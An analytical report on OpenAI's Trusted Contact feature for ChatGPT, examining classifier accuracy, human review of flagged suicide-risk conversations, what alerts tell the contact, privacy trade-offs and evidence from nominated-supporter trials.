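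Flags would also arrive unevenly. Because OpenAI aims to review them in under an hour, it would need spare reviewers for busy periods, or some users would wait longer.

OpenAI describes its reviewers as a "small team". If that means fewer than the 47 people in the example, then fewer than a million users are enrolled, the software produces fewer false flags than in the example, or each review takes much less than ten minutes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at the company that cannot keep up with disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. That group may not be the one that handles Trusted Contact, but the report suggests that the number of staff can be a limit.

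### Who enrols

Enrolled users probably differ from other ChatGPT users. People who have been suicidal before have more reason to set up the feature, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest it to users in distress. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that people with depression use the chatbot differently. Participants with higher scores on a depression questionnaire sought support in 19.8% of their health and mental health conversations, compared with 12.5% for other participants. The paper doesn't show how many participants were suicidal or would enrol.

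If prevalence among enrolled users were 1.5%, ten times OpenAI's estimate for all users, there would be 15,000 real cases. With the same recall and specificity, the software would flag 13,500 of them and 9,850 other people, so its precision would rise from 12% to about 58%. Precision after human review would be about 96%.

If real cases were ten times as common, the same classifier would make ten times as many correct flags and almost as many false alarms as before. It would also miss ten times as many cases, 2,850 in total, and OpenAI would need about 23 reviewers on duty instead of 11.

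Prevalence could also be lower than 0.15% if, as Lockman fears, the people at greatest risk are the least willing to name a contact. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 4% of flags would be correct.

### Moving the threshold

OpenAI can choose the threshold but not how many enrolled users are at risk. The table is again based on one million users and a prevalence of 0.15%, with staff confirming 90% of real cases and rejecting 95% of the others. The recall and specificity in each row are invented.

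| Threshold | Flags per week | Precision of flags | Correct alerts | Mistaken alerts | Missed cases | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (recall 95%, specificity 97%) | 31,380 | 5% | 1,282 | 1,498 | 218 | 31 |
| As above (recall 90%, specificity 99%) | 11,335 | 12% | 1,215 | 499 | 285 | 11 |
| Higher (recall 70%, specificity 99.9%) | 2,049 | 51% | 945 | 50 | 555 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold leads to correct alerts for another 67 people. To find them, staff have to read about 20,000 more conversations, or roughly 300 for each additional person, and they send three times as many mistaken alerts. Raising the threshold removes nine in ten mistaken alerts and most of the review work, but nearly doubles the number of missed cases.

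Real reviewers wouldn't perform equally well in all three rows. With the lower threshold, 95% of the conversations they read would be false alarms, and they might start dismissing real cases out of habit. With the higher threshold, the remaining false alarms would be those that look most like real cases, so reviewers would probably reject fewer than 95% of them.

The right alert threshold depends on a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. A false alarm may only lead to an awkward check-in from a friend, or it may reveal something the user wanted to keep private. A missed case may end in a death, though an alert might not have prevented it.

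### Three different targets

So far, a "real case" has meant a user whose conversations contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, because that is what OpenAI estimated. But staff send an alert when they see a possible serious safety concern, which may be a narrower or broader category. They might decide that someone with explicit indicators is already getting help, or be alarmed by someone who has only hinted. Some of the 285 missed cases may therefore not have warranted an alert under OpenAI's standard.

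Detecting explicit indicators in a conversation is different from predicting a later suicide attempt. OpenAI's estimate implies that 1,500 in a million people have conversations with explicit indicators in a single week. A recent review of suicide prediction uses a general-population rate of about 100 suicide deaths per million people per year. The two populations aren't the same, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the great majority of people with explicit indicators won't die by suicide that year.

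*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 review by Spittal, Guo and colleagues, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms mostly used health records, insurance claims and official registries to predict suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. In the cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, the algorithms classified as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Of the people they classified as high risk, about 6% died by suicide in the studies that predicted suicide, and 17% went to hospital for self-harm in the studies that predicted self-harm.

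The algorithms' specificity was 91–95%, so their precision was low largely because the outcomes were rare. Two of the studies show how much rarity matters. In one, researchers tested an algorithm on 600 children from American emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves. Its specificity was 91.8% and its precision was 90%. In the other, an algorithm predicted suicide within 90 days across nearly 3.6 million records, very few of which belonged to people who died. Its specificity was higher, at 95.6%, but its precision was only 0.3%. Its recall was also lower, but that accounts for little of the difference.

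Spittal and colleagues summarise an algorithm's strength with the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds that a person is a real case by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. The pooled ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. The invented classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity has a ratio of 90, but at a prevalence of 0.15%, only 12% of its flags are correct. With a ratio of 10, about 1.5% would be correct.

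Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should receive intensive treatment, though they judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. These findings may not apply to chats, because a person's current messages may reveal more about immediate danger than older medical records. They are still a good reason not to treat an alert as a prediction of suicide, or the absence of one as a sign that someone is safe.

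### What OpenAI would have to publish

To replace the assumptions with facts, OpenAI would have to publish:

- the number of active enrolled users each week, and the share of them with explicit indicators
- the number of user warnings and alerts each week
- the share of flags, and of alerts, that independent clinicians judge to be correct
- an estimate of how many serious safety concerns the software misses and how many the reviewers dismiss
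- the average time that staff spend on a review
- the definition of a serious safety concern, at least in enough detail to say what the error rates measure.

OpenAI must already have most of the counts, and publishing them wouldn't help anyone avoid a flag. The first example predicts 11,335 warnings and 1,714 alerts a week per million enrolled users, so just the numbers of enrolled users, warnings and alerts would show whether it is roughly right. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists similar gaps in public information about parental alerts, including how many families have linked accounts and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

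The number of Trusted Contact alerts would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people had enrolled. Five hundred alerts would be one for every 20 people if 10,000 had enrolled, but one for every 10,000 people if five million had. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, makes this point about OpenAI's referrals to police, for which the company gave a total but no baseline.

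Recall would be the hardest figure to obtain, because the missed cases are in conversations that nobody has read. In the first example, 150 of the nearly 989,000 unflagged users are missed cases, or about one in 6,600. To find just 50 of them by random sampling, researchers would have to check the conversations of about 330,000 unflagged users. They could check fewer by using a second, more sensitive model to pick out likely misses, as in the Ash audit, but they would then overlook any cases that both models missed.

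## What the human reviewers decide

After a flag, the user finds out first. OpenAI says the warning to the user comes with conversation starters for reaching the trusted contact directly, but it hasn't published the text of the warning or the starters. The starters may resemble the sample phrases in OpenAI's setup instructions for talking to the contact in advance, such as asking them just to listen or to help think through next steps.

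### What the warning promises

OpenAI promises that there will be no human review and no alert without this warning. This is one of its firmest commitments about the feature, since most of its other statements about flags and alerts contain the word "may".

The promise presumably means only that nobody reads a chat for Trusted Contact before the user receives a warning. OpenAI's staff also read chats for other reasons, such as threats to other people, and Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read users' prompts to improve the company's models. OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as receiving a warning. If the user has to have seen it, review might wait until they next look at ChatGPT. If it only has to appear in the chat, staff might start reading before the user knows.

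As OpenAI describes it, the warning notifies users without requesting their permission. They consented by ticking a box during setup, perhaps months earlier and in a calmer state. There is a good argument for getting consent then, because a person in crisis may refuse help they had wanted when thinking clearly, but users need to have understood what they were agreeing to. OpenAI says that the warning mentions the trusted contact, but doesn't say that it mentions the reviewers. Someone who never read the help page could know that a friend may get a message but not that a stranger will read the conversation first. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI hasn't said whether that stops a review already under way.

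OpenAI has published nothing about what people do after they see the warning. Ideally, the user would message the contact, which is close to what the people in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups had asked for. A frightened or embarrassed user might instead stop writing, leaving the reviewer with less information and ChatGPT with no chance to suggest a helpline. Others might keep using ChatGPT but never mention suicide to it again, or switch to a chatbot that can't alert anyone. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had told nobody else, and no one can know whether she would have if she had expected her parents to hear about it.

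OpenAI could measure some of this by counting how many people remove their contact or stop using ChatGPT in the week after a warning, and comparing them with similar users who didn't get one. It can't see whether a user phones a friend.

### The decision and the one-hour target

OpenAI describes the reviewers as "a small team of specially trained people" and says they review every alert before it goes out. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now alert your 'Trusted Contact' in critical moments* (2026) describes them as having the final say. They seem able only to send the alert or withhold it. OpenAI doesn't say they can write to the user, phone the contact or change the message to suit the case.

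The published standard for reviewers is almost the same as the one for the software. The software looks for possible signs of a "serious safety concern", and reviewers send an alert if they think the conversation "may indicate" one. So sending an alert doesn't require more certainty than flagging the conversation for review.

"May indicate" is also a low bar. One reviewer could think there was a 20% chance that the user was in danger and conclude that the conversation may indicate a serious concern, while another might want the danger to be more likely than not. On the help page, OpenAI first writes that staff assess "whether there is a serious safety situation" and then that they send an alert if the conversation "may indicate" one. The difference matters only in doubtful cases, where it could decide whether an alert goes out. The lower bar is easier to defend, because an alert is only a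 request to check in on the user.

OpenAI says it strives to review these cases in under an hour, but it does not appear to have published how often it meets that target. It isn't clear whether the hour starts with the flag or when a case reaches a reviewer, or whether the target applies equally overnight. Even an average review time of under an hour could include long delays. If nine reviews took 20 minutes each and the tenth took five hours, the average would be 48 minutes.

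*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the related alerts for teenagers had not worked as intended, which is a reason to want results as well as targets for Trusted Contact.

### What OpenAI has not said about the reviewers

The reviewers are described as "specially trained", which could mean anything from a psychiatric nurse's training to a short course on company policy. In August 2025, OpenAI described the staff who handle threats to other people as "trained on our usage policies". That isn't clinical training, though the Trusted Contact team may be different. More than 260 physicians belong to the network that informed the feature's design, but OpenAI doesn't say that any of them read flagged conversations.

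Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that people who intend to die by suicide need to be connected to a human who is trained in suicide risk assessment and has the tools to get them into care. OpenAI's reviewers may have that training, but the company has not described any tools they have for getting users into care. Their role ends with a message to the user's trusted contact, who probably has no training.

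It is also unclear who employs the reviewers. OpenAI says it may share information related to trusted contacts with "service providers" that help it run the feature. These could include outside reviewers, but OpenAI doesn't say that service providers read chats. It has outsourced distressing work before. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the difficult conditions of contract workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. That work predates Trusted Contact by more than three years and doesn't show who does the reviewing now.

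OpenAI says staff review "the conversation", which suggests they see all of it, not just the flagged message. OpenAI doesn't say whether they can also open the user's earlier conversations. Access to those would help reviewers judge whether the user is doing worse than usual, but it would also expose far more private material to them.

Several other practices remain undisclosed:

- the hours the team covers and the languages its members read
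- the written criteria they apply, if there are any
- whether a second person checks difficult cases, or a sample of the dismissed ones
- whether a user can correct a misunderstanding before an alert or appeal afterwards
- whether a user learns what the reviewers decided.

Language may be the biggest practical problem. OpenAI offers the feature in most countries, and a small team can't include fluent readers of every language people use with ChatGPT. The team may rely on machine translation for the rest, but translation often loses idioms and irony, which are a large part of what human reviewers are there to catch.

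### Why have a person read the conversation?

The main reason is that people are good at noticing who is speaking and why. A reviewer can see that the despair in a chat belongs to a character in a novel, or that a student is quoting from a case study. *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* gives a less obvious example, from a set of 500 Reddit users whom annotators had labelled for suicide risk. Some had written about a divorce, an illness or a relative's suicide to comfort someone else, and expressed no wish to harm themselves. These users had a separate label because they would otherwise count as false positives, and the study excluded all 52 of them, about one in ten. OpenAI's reviewers can't exclude such cases, so they have to recognise them.

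A second language model might be able to do this as well. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that a model's ratings of simulated conversations involving suicide risk agreed well with clinicians' ratings, and that the models it tested gave very similar ratings when they judged the same conversation several times. The ratings were of how safely a chatbot had behaved, so the result may not apply to judging how much danger a user is in. Even so, accuracy alone may not justify human review for much longer. Responsibility may be a better reason for it, because an alert discloses something very private and many users will want a person to have decided that it was warranted.

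Human review also delays alerts. Software could send one within seconds of a flag, whereas OpenAI is aiming for under an hour.

Reviewers also can't ask the user anything, as far as OpenAI has said. A clinician can ask what a patient meant by a worrying remark, and normally also draws on body language, posture and the patient's long-term history, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Even so, they cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. This doesn't make the reviewers' task hopeless, because recognising that someone is talking about suicide now is easier than predicting what a patient will do later. Text also sometimes contains more than a meeting does, as Rottenberg's chats did.

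### How far trained readers agree

If two trained people often reach different verdicts on the same text, an alert will depend partly on who reads it. The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading when real cases are rare, because two reviewers who each dismissed 95% of conversations at random would agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

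People can agree almost perfectly when the task is simple. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, three experts labeled single sentences from social media as suicidal or non-suicidal and reached a kappa of 0.93. Their guidelines already covered much of what they might have disagreed about. A direct statement of intent to harm oneself counted as suicidal, while general sadness or frustration did not.

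Agreement was much lower (kappa = 0.41) in *Exploring the Risk of Suicide in Real Time on Spanish Twitter*, where three evaluators decided which of 2,509 tweets were relevant to suicide risk. They were unanimous on 83% of the tweets, but nearly all of those were tweets that none of them thought relevant. Of the 491 tweets that at least one evaluator marked as relevant, all three marked only 68, or 14%.

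The number of alerts could also depend heavily on the rule about second opinions. If the tweets had been flagged conversations and "relevant" had meant "send an alert", there would have been 491 alerts if one vote was enough, 216 with a majority and 68 if the vote had to be unanimous. OpenAI's reviewers may well agree more often, because a full conversation gives them more context than a tweet.

Breaking the judgement into smaller questions seems to help, though more for some questions than others. For *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts*, two raters answered a long list of questions about each post. They agreed every time on whether the writer had a legal problem, 90% of the time on whether there was a crisis in the two weeks before or after, and 80% of the time on whether the writer wanted to get better. A similar checklist could help OpenAI's reviewers be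 consistent about facts, but they would still have to decide what the answers mean as a whole.

Professionals who meet the person don't always agree either. *Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients* compared the judgements of treating clinicians with structured assessments by trained raters for 218 young patients with mood disorders. The two matched for 70% of the patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.335, a measure of agreement that usually treats near misses as less serious than complete mismatches. The clinicians had recorded no suicidality in 15 of the 30 patients whose structured assessments found suicidal acts. The patients were teenagers in treatment rather than adults using a chatbot, and the assessors weren't working from written text. But if professionals differ this much after seeing a patient, people reading a chat probably don't always agree.

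OpenAI reported 71–77% agreement among clinicians, but they were rating model replies, not users' risk, and the agreement is less impressive after correcting for chance. If each clinician approved of half the replies, any two would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved of 70%, kappa would be between about 0.31 and 0.45.

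Jafari and colleagues also studied replies and found less agreement. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 language model answers to invented mental health prompts. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of consistency, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm. Poor agreement isn't inevitable, since *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* found clinicians generally consistent when they rated how safely chatbots had handled simulated suicide risk. Both studies used a rubric, so using one can't fully explain the difference.

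Interviews in Jafari and colleagues' study suggest that the three psychiatrists may have disagreed because their priorities differed, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Each was fairly consistent, but their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

If OpenAI's reviewers differ in the same way, adding more of them would not solve the problem, because the outcome of a vote would depend on whether most of them were cautious or permissive. OpenAI would have to set the standard in its written instructions, for example by telling staff to send an alert whenever they are unsure. It may have done so already, but enrolled users have no way of knowing.

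### What the work does to reviewers

The Pulitzer Center's article on OpenAI staff who read disturbing chats begins with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. Her team may not have been the one that handles Trusted Contact, but her description would also fit the work of reviewing its alerts. In the earlier example of a million enrolled users, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would read 48 conversations in an eight-hour shift, and about six would be real cases.

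OpenAI has published no error rates by shift, workload or length of service, so it is harder to say how this affects reviewers' decisions. A tired reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may skim the next conversation and miss the one sentence that matters. A reviewer who is still upset by a recent case may send alerts that they would have held back a month earlier. Reviewers may be more inclined to send an unnecessary alert, which usually leads to an awkward phone call at worst, than to dismiss a conversation that could come up in court if the user dies.

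Reviewers may also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. A therapist usually sees the patient again, but OpenAI has not described any way for its reviewers to find out whether the user was in danger or whether the trusted contact reached them. Without that feedback, a reviewer could be too strict or too lenient for months and not notice. OpenAI could check for this by mixing the queue with old conversations that several clinicians had already judged, then comparing the reviewers' decisions with the clinicians'. It hasn't said whether it does this, or whether reviewers get counselling, limits on shift length or time away from the material.

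### Two invented cases

Owen is 34 and has named his sister as his trusted contact. At ten one evening, he tells ChatGPT that he intends to end his life that night. He is writing about himself, not telling a story or quoting someone. The software flags the conversation, and ChatGPT gives him a crisis line, warns him that it may notify his sister and suggests a way to start a message to her, but Owen doesn't answer.

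For Owen, speed matters far more than fine judgement. His conversation needs almost no interpretation, so nearly any trained reviewer would send the alert, and a second opinion would only waste time. The reviewer opens the conversation at 10:25, so his sister could have the message by half past ten. If there were a three-hour queue, the reviewer would make the same correct decision at one in the morning, when his sister is probably asleep. OpenAI's pages on Trusted Contact don't mention any stronger step the reviewer could take, such as calling an ambulance.

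Ruth, a novelist, spends an afternoon working with ChatGPT on a chapter in which the main character decides to die. Between drafts, she mentions that she has hardly slept since her divorce and that she rather envies the character. The software flags the conversation and Ruth gets the warning. She is annoyed and explains that she is writing a novel.

One reviewer might see pages of obvious fiction and a tired joke, and dismiss the flag. Another might notice the lack of sleep, the divorce and the envy, and think that people sometimes use a character to say what they can't say as themselves. The second reviewer has the better case under the published standard, because the conversation "may" indicate a serious safety concern even if it probably doesn't. Ruth could still be at risk even if her explanation is true. OpenAI has not said whether reviewers see what a user writes after the warning,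 so the reviewer may not know about her explanation.

The reviewer may also not know the contact's current relationship to the user. Ruth named her husband as her Trusted Contact two years into their marriage, and they have just divorced. The setup form asks for a contact's name, email address and phone number, but not their relationship to the user, so it wouldn't show that the alert would go to her ex-husband. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, her ex-husband won't receive anything. But Ruth has seen the warning, and unless OpenAI tells her what the reviewers decided, she may have to ask him whether he received an alert.

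## What the contact is told and what is withheld

If the reviewers send alerts about both Owen and Ruth, Owen's sister and Ruth's ex-husband will probably get the same message except for the name. OpenAI's main help page gives a sample of what an alert "may look like", and only the name in it changes from user to user.

### The sample alert

In the opening of the sample message, OpenAI tells the contact that it "recently detected" a conversation in which the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". "Recently" should usually mean the past hour or two, because OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, but a contact who doesn't know about that target can't work this out.

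The sample mentions only suicide, but OpenAI wrote at launch that the alert would give self-harm as the general reason. If staff sent the sample's wording about someone who injures themselves without wanting to die, the contact would read something false and more frightening than the truth. OpenAI may have another version for such cases, but it hasn't published one.

The sample then says that the recipient is the user's trusted contact and asks them to reach out. It says small actions, such as expressing care, can make a difference, and links to tips on starting a supportive conversation. It also says contacts don't have to act as a counsellor or keep the user safe.

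The last part cautions that OpenAI's systems may not interpret every conversation perfectly and that the alert may not match what the user is feeling now. It then tells a contact who fears for the user's immediate safety to call the local emergency services or a crisis helpline.

The sample alert does not mention human review. It refers to "our systems", so a contact who has forgotten how the feature works could think the alert is automatic and take it less seriously than they should. Adding a sentence about the reviewer would fix this, but the contact would then also learn that a stranger has read material they aren't allowed to see.

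Alerts can arrive by email, text message or WhatsApp, or in the ChatGPT app if the contact has an account. If the contact has no account and the user supplied only an email address, the alert can come only by email, and the contact might not read it until morning. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses every available channel at once, sends a reminder or checks that the contact has opened the message.

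### Privacy and its cost to the contact

OpenAI does not share transcripts or chat details with the contact. The sample alert has no quotations, summary or urgency rating, so the contact can't tell whether the user described a plan for tonight or made one bleak remark.

OpenAI has a good reason for withholding details, which is to protect the user's privacy. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they want to die may also have told it about an affair, a debt or a drug problem, or complained about the trusted contact. The alert reveals none of this. *Suicide-safer universities* (2022), Universities UK's guide for British universities on involving students' trusted contacts, similarly suggests that sharing less may be a proportionate way to protect both safety and privacy when a full account would reveal, for example, a student's sexual orientation. But university staff decide what to leave out for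 each student, while OpenAI leaves out the same things for everyone.

Limiting what the contact is told may also make people more willing to enrol, although the evidence for this is indirect. The University of Bristol asks students to name a contact when they register and again each year, and invites them to agree in advance that the university may share serious concerns about their wellbeing. Universities UK reports that more than 90% have agreed since the policy began in 2017. So most students will accept this kind of arrangement when their university asks, but the figure doesn't show that they would refuse if the contact were told more.

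Bristol also studied what put students off opting in. Some didn't know what would happen after the university notified their contact, or thought their problems weren't serious enough. Others doubted that the contact could cope emotionally, or wanted the university to treat them as independent adults. Withholding chat details does little to address these concerns, though publishing a sample alert helps with the first. Students with anxiety and depression were less likely to opt in, which fits Jennifer Lockman's doubts about who will set up Trusted Contact.

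The alert still reveals that the user talked about suicide, which for many people will be the most private thing in the conversation. OpenAI also can't control whom the contact tells, and in its guidance it suggests involving another trusted person if the contact can't reach the user.

The missing details matter most when the user doesn't answer the contact's call. If the user answers, the contact can ask what is wrong, and the user can decide how much to explain. If not, the contact has to decide whether to call the emergency services based on an alert that would have the same wording if staff had mistaken a novel for a real crisis. In the earlier example of a million enrolled users, 499 of the 1,714 weekly alerts (about three in ten) were mistaken.

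OpenAI could tell contacts more without quoting the conversation. Adding the time of the conversation would reveal almost nothing and would help a contact who finds the message the next morning. An urgency rating is harder to justify. A high rating might persuade Owen's sister to drive over at once, but a low one might lead a contact to put off calling someone whose danger the reviewer had underestimated. Whether a rating would help depends on how well reviewers can judge urgency from text, and OpenAI has published nothing about that.

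### OpenAI's advice to contacts

OpenAI gives contacts fairly detailed guidance, which it says is based on expert advice from third parties. It advises them to find a private moment, begin calmly and listen without rushing to solve the problem. It also advises them not to play down the person's feelings, pass judgement or use guilt, for instance by saying how much a suicide would hurt the family.

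A contact who is worried that the person may be suicidal should ask them directly. If the answer is yes, the contact can ask whether the person is thinking of acting today or soon, and what would help them feel safe. The contact should then offer to find professional help or call a crisis line together, and agree with the person on when to talk again.

OpenAI tells contacts to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger, has a plan to harm themselves or cannot stay safe. If the person doesn't respond, it tells the contact to try another way to reach them and consider asking someone else to check. If the person answers but doesn't want to talk, it tells the contact to respect that, provided they believe the person can stay safe for now. This is a lot to ask of a friend, since even clinicians predict suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

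OpenAI says contacts can keep the conversation general at first, for example by telling the person that they haven't seemed like themselves lately. This opening could backfire. A contact who had noticed nothing would be making it up, and the user has been warned that the contact may hear from ChatGPT, so they may well guess the real reason for the call. Mentioning the alert early on would usually be better.

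OpenAI tells contacts that, according to research, asking someone about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Reviews of the evidence support this, though many people fear that asking will put the idea into someone's head. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm from asking. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress.

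Those reviews can't rule out a small effect, and they mainly concern questions from researchers and health workers. They didn't cover a call from a friend who has just received an alert from OpenAI. If such a call did harm, the user feeling exposed would be a more likely cause than the question itself. A contact who is already on the phone therefore has little reason to avoid asking.

### Trials of nominated supporters

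No one seems to have published a trial of Trusted Contact. The closest evidence comes from the Youth-Nominated Support Team, or YST, a programme in which adolescents in psychiatric hospitals name adults to support them after they leave.

The first trial, *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*, randomly assigned 289 adolescents to usual treatment with or without the programme. Six months later, the researchers found no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts. Girls in the programme reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but that analysis counted only those assigned to the programme who received it. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the full randomised groups, because people who complete a programme may differ from those who drop out.

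A second trial tested a revised version with 448 patients aged 13 to 17 who had reported a suicide attempt or serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019), a review by the American philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, describes the supporters' role. Each adolescent named an average of 3.4 adults from family, school or the community. The adults attended a session on the young person's problems and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide, and how to talk with adolescents. They then kept in regular contact with the young person for three months, and staff phoned the adults every week to offer support. According to the University of Michigan's Depression Center, 656 adults received these calls.

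After six weeks, the adolescents in the programme had fewer suicidal thoughts than those who received only usual treatment. By 12 months that difference had disappeared, and the researchers found no clear effect on suicide attempts, depression or substance use during the year.

The researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years after the young people joined the trial. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (2019) reports that 13 of the 225 people who received only usual treatment had died, compared with 2 of the 223 in the programme. The risk of death was 6.6 times as high without the programme, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 29, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

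| Cause of death | Usual treatment only | With YST |
|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 8 | 0 |
| Suicide | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |

Most of the gap comes from overdoses. Some of those may have been suicides that nobody could confirm, but the difference in confirmed suicides was not statistically significant.

Arnold Ventures considers the trial well conducted. It also notes that the programme group had reported more alcohol and drug use at the start, which would normally raise that group's death rate. But the researchers hadn't chosen mortality as a main outcome in advance, and a study that looks at many outcomes is more likely to find a striking difference by chance. The three months of support also had no clear effect on suicide attempts or drug use in the first year, so it is hard to explain how it could have prevented deaths years later.

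Other reviewers have found the same result hard to interpret. SPRC, an American suicide prevention centre, says in *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality* that there were too few deaths to draw firm conclusions. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, rated the revised version "No Effects" in 2014. The rating is now "Promising", according to the National Mentoring Resource Center's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*.

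Trials of other treatments don't settle the matter. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self-harm* combined 24 trials with 3,470 participants in total and counted 6 deaths among those who received an intervention and 15 among the others. The pooled difference was not statistically significant. The trials tested therapeutic interventions in general, so they provide little evidence about nominated supporters.

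A trusted contact gets far less help than a YST supporter did. The programme gave each adolescent a small group of adults who had training, knew the treatment plan and could talk to staff every week. With Trusted Contact, an adult user has one person, who receives a short message and a link. That person may not have known anything was wrong, and the user may not be in treatment.

Even if the programme in the second trial did prevent deaths, that is therefore poor evidence for Trusted Contact. The lack of a lasting effect on suicidal thoughts is a reason to doubt that one message would reduce a user's long-term risk. But an alert could still help if it prompts someone to phone the user that night, which neither trial tested.

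YST also had someone else check the adolescents' choices, a safeguard that Trusted Contact lacks. Parents had to approve the supporters in the second trial, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In a pilot now recruiting at Columbia University, a specialist must also judge each adult suitable, according to the trial's listing on Syfrah.

### When the contact can't help or makes things worse

OpenAI advises users to pick someone they know well and have an ongoing relationship with, such as a relative or close friend, but it describes no check on the contact's suitability beyond the age limit. Most adults would object if a company vetted their friends, but a bad choice may become apparent only when the alert goes out.

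The most dangerous contact is an abusive partner, who may have pressed the user to name them. An alert would tell that partner that the user is vulnerable, which they could use to justify closer control or bring up in a custody dispute. The user can't remove them secretly, because OpenAI notifies contacts when they are removed. Letting users delay that notice would help those who need time to get to safety.

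Bristol handles this risk case by case. A small group of senior staff decides whether to involve a student's contact, which happened 98 times in the 2021–22 academic year. The university considers any history of trauma, how able the contact is to help, and whether the disclosure might put the student off seeking support. It usually tells the student first and involves them in deciding what to share. OpenAI's reviewers would know that a contact was abusive only if the user had mentioned it, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they could then withhold the alert.

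Estrangement is more common and easier to deal with. Ruth would probably have removed her ex-husband if something had reminded her that he was still her contact. Universities UK recommends that universities ask students to update their contacts every year, because students' preferences change. OpenAI could send a similar reminder, but its help pages don't mention one.

According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, a contact who has accepted but wants to leave must write to OpenAI Support, and removal can take up to a week. An alert could therefore reach someone who has already asked to stop. The user learns only that the person is unable to be their contact at the moment, which spares both of them an explanation. Declining an invitation is more final because the same user can never invite that person again. This prevents pestering, but it also rules out a friend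 who declined because the text message looked like a scam.

A contact who is asleep can't help until morning, however well the user chose. Owen and his sister could use the conversation that OpenAI recommends having beforehand to agree whom she should ring if he doesn't answer, and who has a key to his flat.

Other contacts may react too strongly. A frightened parent who can't get through might call the police, who could then visit someone who had been writing fiction. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but an alert can still lead to a police visit, and the contact must decide whether to call with less information than OpenAI's reviewers had. If the danger is real, that call may save a life. For a contact who is unsure, a crisis helpline is a useful alternative. OpenAI's guidance notes that a trained listener can help them think through what to do.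 The sample alert mentions helplines but doesn't explain that they can advise the contact as well as the user.

Alerts can also be hard on the contact. *What Is Helpful and What Is Challenging for the Caregivers*, a review about people caring for suicidal young people, describes their burden as immense. Some carers felt blindsided, and some became so distressed that they considered suicide themselves. Carers coped better when they had support of their own. A friend who gets one alert has a much smaller burden than a full-time carer, but OpenAI doesn't describe any follow-up for contacts after an alert.

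A false alert can damage trust even if everyone behaves well. The user may feel that ChatGPT has informed on them, and the contact may not believe the user's denial. Ruth could show her ex-husband the chapter to prove that she was writing a novel, but she would have to scroll past what she had said about the divorce. She could also point to the alert's caution that the system may have misread her, but so could someone who was in real danger and wanted to be left alone. After one or two false alerts, a contact might accept that explanation too quickly.

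## How similar alert systems have performed

Nobody seems to have published an outside test of Trusted Contact's alerts, and OpenAI has released no data on what happened after it sent them. NPR checked only whether people could find and set up the feature. The evidence therefore has to come from other systems that scan what people write and alert someone else when it looks alarming.

OpenAI's parental alerts are the closest match because Trusted Contact builds on them. Tests of these alerts can show whether a message arrives and how long it takes, but not how adult users or their chosen contacts would respond. The tests also don't show whether an alert protects anyone, because the testers only pretended to be in danger. School monitoring software has produced more data on what adults do after an alert, but students rarely choose to use it. Two older social media systems, one from Facebook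 and one from the British charity Samaritans, monitored people who had never agreed to it.

### Early tests of parental alerts

When OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, it planned to contact parents within a few hours if staff confirmed a concern, according to Bitdefender, a security software company. Less than a month later, Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, reported that alerts about suicide or self-harm "frequently arrived over 24 hours later". It didn't say how many alerts it received or how many conversations produced none, so the finding is evidence of long delays but not of how often the system missed a case.

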